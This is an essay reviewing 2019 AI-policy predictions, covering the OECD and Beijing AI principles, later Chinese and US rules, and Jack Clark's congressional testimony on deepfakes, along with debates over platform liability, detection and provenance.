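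Just before this revision, the OECD reviewed the principles' success in *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It found that 41 of the 46 countries then signed up had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017, and counted 850 policy initiatives from those countries and the EU. These totals are weak evidence of the principles' effect, because national officials reported the initiatives themselves and most governments would probably have written an AI strategy in those years anyway.

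The report's specific cases are better evidence. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles for their national strategies, and Britain and Israel wrote economy-wide principles that reflect the OECD's. The US standards agency NIST used a related OECD scheme for classifying AI systems in its risk management guidance, but the guidance is voluntary.

Van der Merwe was right that the OECD text could shape law, though its clearest effect on law so far has been to supply a definition. The EU developed the AI Act's main duties and prohibitions through its own legislative work, and the Act's preamble cites the seven requirements that the EU expert group published in April 2019.

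### Whether the Beijing text predicted China's rules

Clark wrote in issue 149 that readers should see the Beijing principles as a "prism" for how the Chinese government would seek to regulate aspects of AI, and his headline called them "China's AI principles". But TechNode pointed out that this was not a central government document and so lacked the leadership's full authority, though it might be a step towards an official position.

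China has since made binding rules, mostly through the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates what people can publish online. The main ones cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI services for the public (August 2023). Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

Parts of the Beijing text match these rules well. The drafters recommended detailed guidelines for different fields, and China took a similar approach by regulating AI one application at a time. The 2022 rules let users turn off personalised recommendations, which resembles the clause on withdrawing from a service. The generative AI rules forbid companies from using an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms to create a monopoly.

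But the most distinctive feature of the rules is political control of content, which none of the 15 clauses in the Beijing principles deals with. Companies offering generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that could undermine state power or national unity. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government.

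New America had noticed a better clue in the industry pledge, writing that phrases such as "secure/safe and controllable" would fit the pledge into wider trends in how China governed digital technology. In issue 152, van der Merwe also thought the two later texts suggested an outline of the state's approach, because the groups behind them had close links to the government. That was a sound reason and a stronger basis for a forecast than Clark had for the Beijing text, although neither later document set out the content rules either.

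### Whether agreement led to cooperation

Van der Merwe made the third prediction, also in Clark's issue 152. He found it "heartening" that different countries' principles were converging, and thought this should bode well for international cooperation on the ethics of advanced AI.

China and the United States both accepted the principles in the G20 statement, which ministers had agreed two weeks earlier, but they may have understood them differently. The 2019 texts dealt mainly with how companies and governments should treat the people affected by AI, and apart from the Beijing drafters' wish to avoid a race, they did not address rivalry between states. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train large AI systems, and the shared principles gave neither side a way to settle the dispute.

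China has also not joined the Global Partnership on AI, the main body that puts the OECD principles into practice. The partnership, which joined forces with the OECD in 2024, had 46 member countries by February 2026, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

Direct talks made more progress in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

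These talks are the kind of cooperation van der Merwe hoped for, but there is little reason to credit the 2019 principles for them. The talks came seven years later, when AI was far more powerful, and concerned incidents and military decisions, which neither the OECD nor the Beijing text mentions. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, which makes it harder to hold either government to it than to the non-binding principles of 2019.

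## Jack Clark's testimony to Congress on deepfakes

On 13 June 2019, three weeks after ministers adopted the OECD principles, which did not mention misinformation, the US House Intelligence Committee questioned four experts about deepfakes. The transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), opens with the chairman, Adam Schiff, warning that social media companies needed policies on faked media now because 2021 would be too late to protect the 2020 elections.

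### Two altered videos and four witnesses

Much of the discussion concerned a video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, appeared to slur her words. Someone had slowed down a recording of a real speech without using AI, so experts called it a "cheapfake". It had more than 3 million views, according to an Associated Press report in the Southeast Missourian. YouTube removed the video, Facebook left it up but slowed its spread, and Twitter took no action, as Ferran and Gallagher (2019) reported in *After manipulated Zuckerberg, Pelosi videos, lawmakers grasp for 'deepfake' answers*.

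The committee also discussed a true deepfake, in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed to boast of controlling the future. Two British artists had posted it on Instagram, which Facebook owns, as a satire on the company's influence. Facebook declined to remove it, and the three witnesses who commented agreed with that decision.

Clark testified alongside Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, and Clint Watts, who studied online influence campaigns at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The fourth witness, David Doermann of the University at Buffalo, had started a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to detect altered media. Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sent a written statement.

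Clark had asked for ideas through an online form posted on Twitter, and about 25 people from industry, academia, journalism and other professions replied. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) lists six themes from their answers. Such a form is an easy way to find ideas that a witness has missed. For example, watermarking (building a recognisable mark into AI-made media) appears in his testimony only as a suggestion from respondents.

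The form could not show what AI researchers in general believed, because the respondents were volunteers who had come across Clark's request. He also did not report how many held each view. One theme in the responses was that governments should not regulate basic AI research, a view that suited many of the people likely to answer.

### Why Clark expected fakes to get worse

Clark began by explaining that faking works by taking the patterns in one set of data and applying them to another, so that one person's voice sounds like someone else's. Many of the same techniques help scientists analyse health data or engineers design bridges. Clark called AI "omni-use", meaning that it has so many uses, good and bad, that it is hard to restrict one use without restricting others. He argued that researchers would keep improving these techniques for good reasons, and that people who wanted to deceive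 would borrow them.

A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card was enough to make a deepfake, and while preparing his testimony Clark found free tools for training deepfake systems in a web browser. He concluded that fakes would become cheaper and more convincing, and that no single technical fix would last. People would have to distrust digital media unless they had evidence that it was authentic. He also thought that many useful controls would not involve AI, such as making it harder for criminals to fake a phone number, which would hinder scams that use synthetic voices.

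Three days before the hearing, in issue 150, Clark had covered some evidence for the claim about quality. *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019) describes a program that changes what a person says on film when the user edits the transcript. It searches the footage for mouth movements that match the new words, stitches them together on a 3D model of the face, and turns the result into realistic video. In the researchers' test, participants rated edited clips as real 59.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% and 82.2% for two sets of untouched clips.

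Clark described this as a test on about 2,900 people, but that was roughly the number of ratings. The 138 participants gave 2,993, about 22 each, and the clips showed only two speakers. The gap in ratings between edited and genuine video is still too large to explain by chance.

The participants also knew that the study was about video editing, which probably made them suspicious, since almost a fifth of their ratings of genuine clips fell short of "real". Casual viewers might be easier to fool. But in 30% of ratings of edited clips, participants disagreed that the clip looked real, about three times the rate for genuine clips, so the program was still some way from being undetectable.

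It also needed about an hour of footage of the speaker for its best results. The following year, *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (Yao and Fried, 2020) cut this to two or three minutes by borrowing mouth movements from a long video of another person. The program produced each edit in about 40 seconds. This is good support for Clark's forecast, because two minutes of footage exist for almost anyone with a social media account, not just for the politicians and actors who have an hour.

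Issue 151 included evidence on the cost of spreading a message. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had set up a website called "Down With Stalin" and paid $250 for a Russian-language troll campaign against it. The money bought 730 tweets from 25 accounts and 100 posts on forums and blogs, at about 30 cents per tweet or post. Some people objected to an Alphabet company buying such a campaign, and one researcher said it could look like meddling in Russian politics.

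Clark's headline for this item was about buying "AI-infused cyberattacks", but he did not report that the seller had used any AI. The purchase suggests that spreading disinformation was already cheap without AI, though it does not show that the campaign persuaded anyone.

### What Clark proposed

Clark's technical proposals dealt mainly with detection. Developers often trained two networks together, a generator that made fakes and a detector that tried to spot them, and the generator learned from its failures. A better detector could therefore help produce a better generator. Clark wanted research into whether detectors could keep an advantage in the long run. Meanwhile, platforms could combine detectors with other signals, such as whether the account that uploaded a video behaved like a bot, so that a forger would have to fool several systems at once.

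He also wanted platforms to show a file's provenance, a record of where it came from and how people had edited it. If a video came unaltered from a phone's camera, the platform would confirm this. If the source was unclear, the platform would prominently label the provenance as unknown. Editing software could export a log of every change.

A log could have exposed the Pelosi video, which a detector looking for traces of AI would have missed. But it would have worked only if the person who slowed the video down had used software that kept a log and had left the log attached. Doermann also said at the hearing that people crop, compress or recolour nearly everything they post, so he preferred a report on what had changed to a simple mark of authenticity.

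Clark suggested that social media companies and news organisations should privately train and share large generators and detectors. This would show them what the latest systems could do before forgers used those systems widely. The idea was similar to OpenAI's private sharing of GPT-2.

Clark mainly wanted the federal government to help measure AI. He wrote that nobody knew how good synthetic media had become, or how well existing systems could recognise it, because researchers judged quality in many different ways. He asked the government to bring companies and academics together to agree on standard measures. He also asked it to build a permanent team to track AI progress that mattered to national security. At the hearing he added that officials could for years have been compiling such figures from published papers and code.

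His other federal measures were:

- education about AI for children and adults, for which he cited a free online course from Finland;
- steady funding for detection research, including DARPA's programme;
- government-backed competitions for tools that identify and track fakes;
- studies of how other fields, such as gene editing and nuclear research, prepare for misuse of their work.

Clark suspected that large-scale regulation would be needed later, but he did not ask for it yet. None of his proposals would have restricted what a lab like OpenAI could build.

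### The dispute over law and platforms

Citron (2019), in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, put more weight on the law, because deepfakes were already hurting people. Her main example was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had exposed political corruption. In April 2018, anonymous users spread a deepfake sex video of her, along with her home address. Ayyub received death and rape threats and stayed off online platforms for several months.

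Citron told the committee that even in the United States the video's creator would probably have escaped prosecution. Federal cyberstalking law requires repeated conduct by the same person, and each member of an online mob may post only once. A victim could sue for defamation, but that is expensive, and she would first have to find the creator.

Platforms also faced little legal risk, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from liability for what their users post. Citron wanted to limit this protection to companies with reasonable moderation practices. Courts would judge a company's general approach rather than single decisions. When a member asked who would define "reasonable", she replied that courts already did this in negligence cases.

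Citron also thought platforms should have taken down the Pelosi video. Jim Himes, a Democratic member of the committee, called this one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, because a similar rule might lead platforms to remove satire of politicians. Citron said she would exempt satire and parody, but moderators would still have to decide what qualifies.

Clark and Doermann doubted that Congress could restore editorial responsibility for online content. Clark expected people to set up new platforms to escape any rules, and suggested holding users responsible for some of what they posted. This suggestion would do little about anonymous or foreign users, whom Citron had described as hard to bring to court.

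Doermann wanted platforms to delay posts while software checked them, much as broadcasters delay live television. Twitter told ABC News that checking every tweet was not realistic. Doermann's evidence partly supports Twitter's position. He said that with the right hardware, analysts could assess a single video in 15 or 20 minutes, but nobody could yet do this at scale. In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2019) described detection as a race that might never end, with far more people making fakes than catching them.

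In *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, Watts (2019) expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against the United States, though he thought the greatest threat might come from private groups at home. He recommended a law banning US officials from making fakes, and signatures that would verify when and where a recording was made. At the hearing he also supported sanctions on foreign troll farms. He wanted platforms to send a post to human reviewers if it was spreading unusually fast, might cause violence, or concerned elected officials or public institutions. He did not want them to remove every synthetic video.

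### How large was the threat?

Westling (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, was much less alarmed. Like the critic who had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, he argued that society would adapt once people knew about the technology. He noted that newspapers had responded to photo editing with codes of ethics, and that no major legislation had been needed. He also argued that people believe a fake mainly because it fits their views or comes from someone they trust, so realism matters less than it seems to. The Pelosi video supports this point, since a crude edit reached millions.

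Much of the disagreement depends on whether corrections reach the people who saw the fakes. Clark told Schiff that only a tiny minority of the Pelosi video's viewers would learn that someone had doctored it, but he gave no figures. Westling cited a faked picture of a school shooting survivor tearing up the US Constitution. The picture had about 5,000 likes and shares before it was exposed, while one tweet debunking it had more than 350,000. This is only one case, and the people who shared the correction may not have been those the picture had fooled.

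Westling's argument is weakest for cases like Ayyub's. A sex video can humiliate its target and attract threats even if every viewer knows it is fake, so public awareness offers her little protection.

Teaching people about deepfakes also makes it easier for someone to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, a problem Citron and her co-author Robert Chesney call the "liar's dividend". Clark cited Gabon, where awareness of deepfakes had made people suspicious of a government video around the time of an attempted coup. Citron still supported public education, but wanted it to include a warning about this tactic.

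### Regulatory markets

Less than a month before the hearing, issue 147 covered a plan by Clark and Gillian Hadfield for much stricter oversight of AI companies than Clark asked Congress for. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they argued that governments should let a market invent more of the regulation.

Under the plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants, for example in road safety, and licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. AI companies choose which of these will regulate them. The regulators compete to find better methods, such as new tests or monitoring software. Each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence, which is meant to stop them from competing by lowering standards.

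The main objection is that companies will look for the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Clark and Hadfield's safeguard is the threat that a regulator could lose its licence. In their later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they accepted that governments would need enough expertise to judge results and make this threat credible. Results are hardest to judge for rare disasters, because a bad regulator may look good for years. *Both eyes open* (2023), which presents a mathematical model of such markets, also raises the question of whether AI companies would buy the start-ups that regulate them.

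A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took up part of the idea by proposing that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and given developers some legal protection, whereas Clark and Hadfield wanted oversight to be compulsory. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

### What governments and companies took up

Provenance records have made the most visible progress of the proposals in Clark's testimony. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its open standard lets cameras and editing software attach a signed history to a file, much like the log Clark described. A forger can still avoid such software, and a screenshot does not preserve the history.

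China's 2025 rule makes labelling compulsory, and the EU's AI Act requires synthetic media to carry a mark that software can read. These rules are closer to the watermarking that Clark's respondents suggested than to his own plan, which relied on platforms.

Detection competitions were also held, though companies led the best-known one. In Facebook's contest, which ended in 2020, the winning program correctly classified only about 65% of unseen videos. Generators and detectors have both changed greatly since then, but the result was an early sign that Clark and Doermann were right not to rely on detection alone.

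In December 2020, Congress passed a law directing two federal science agencies to support research on synthetic media and on standards for examining it. The law was a modest version of the measurement effort Clark had requested, without the permanent team he wanted.

Congress moved closer to Citron's position on liability than to Clark's. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act would help someone in Ayyub's position, but it does not cover political fakes such as the Pelosi video. It also did not change the wording of Section 230.
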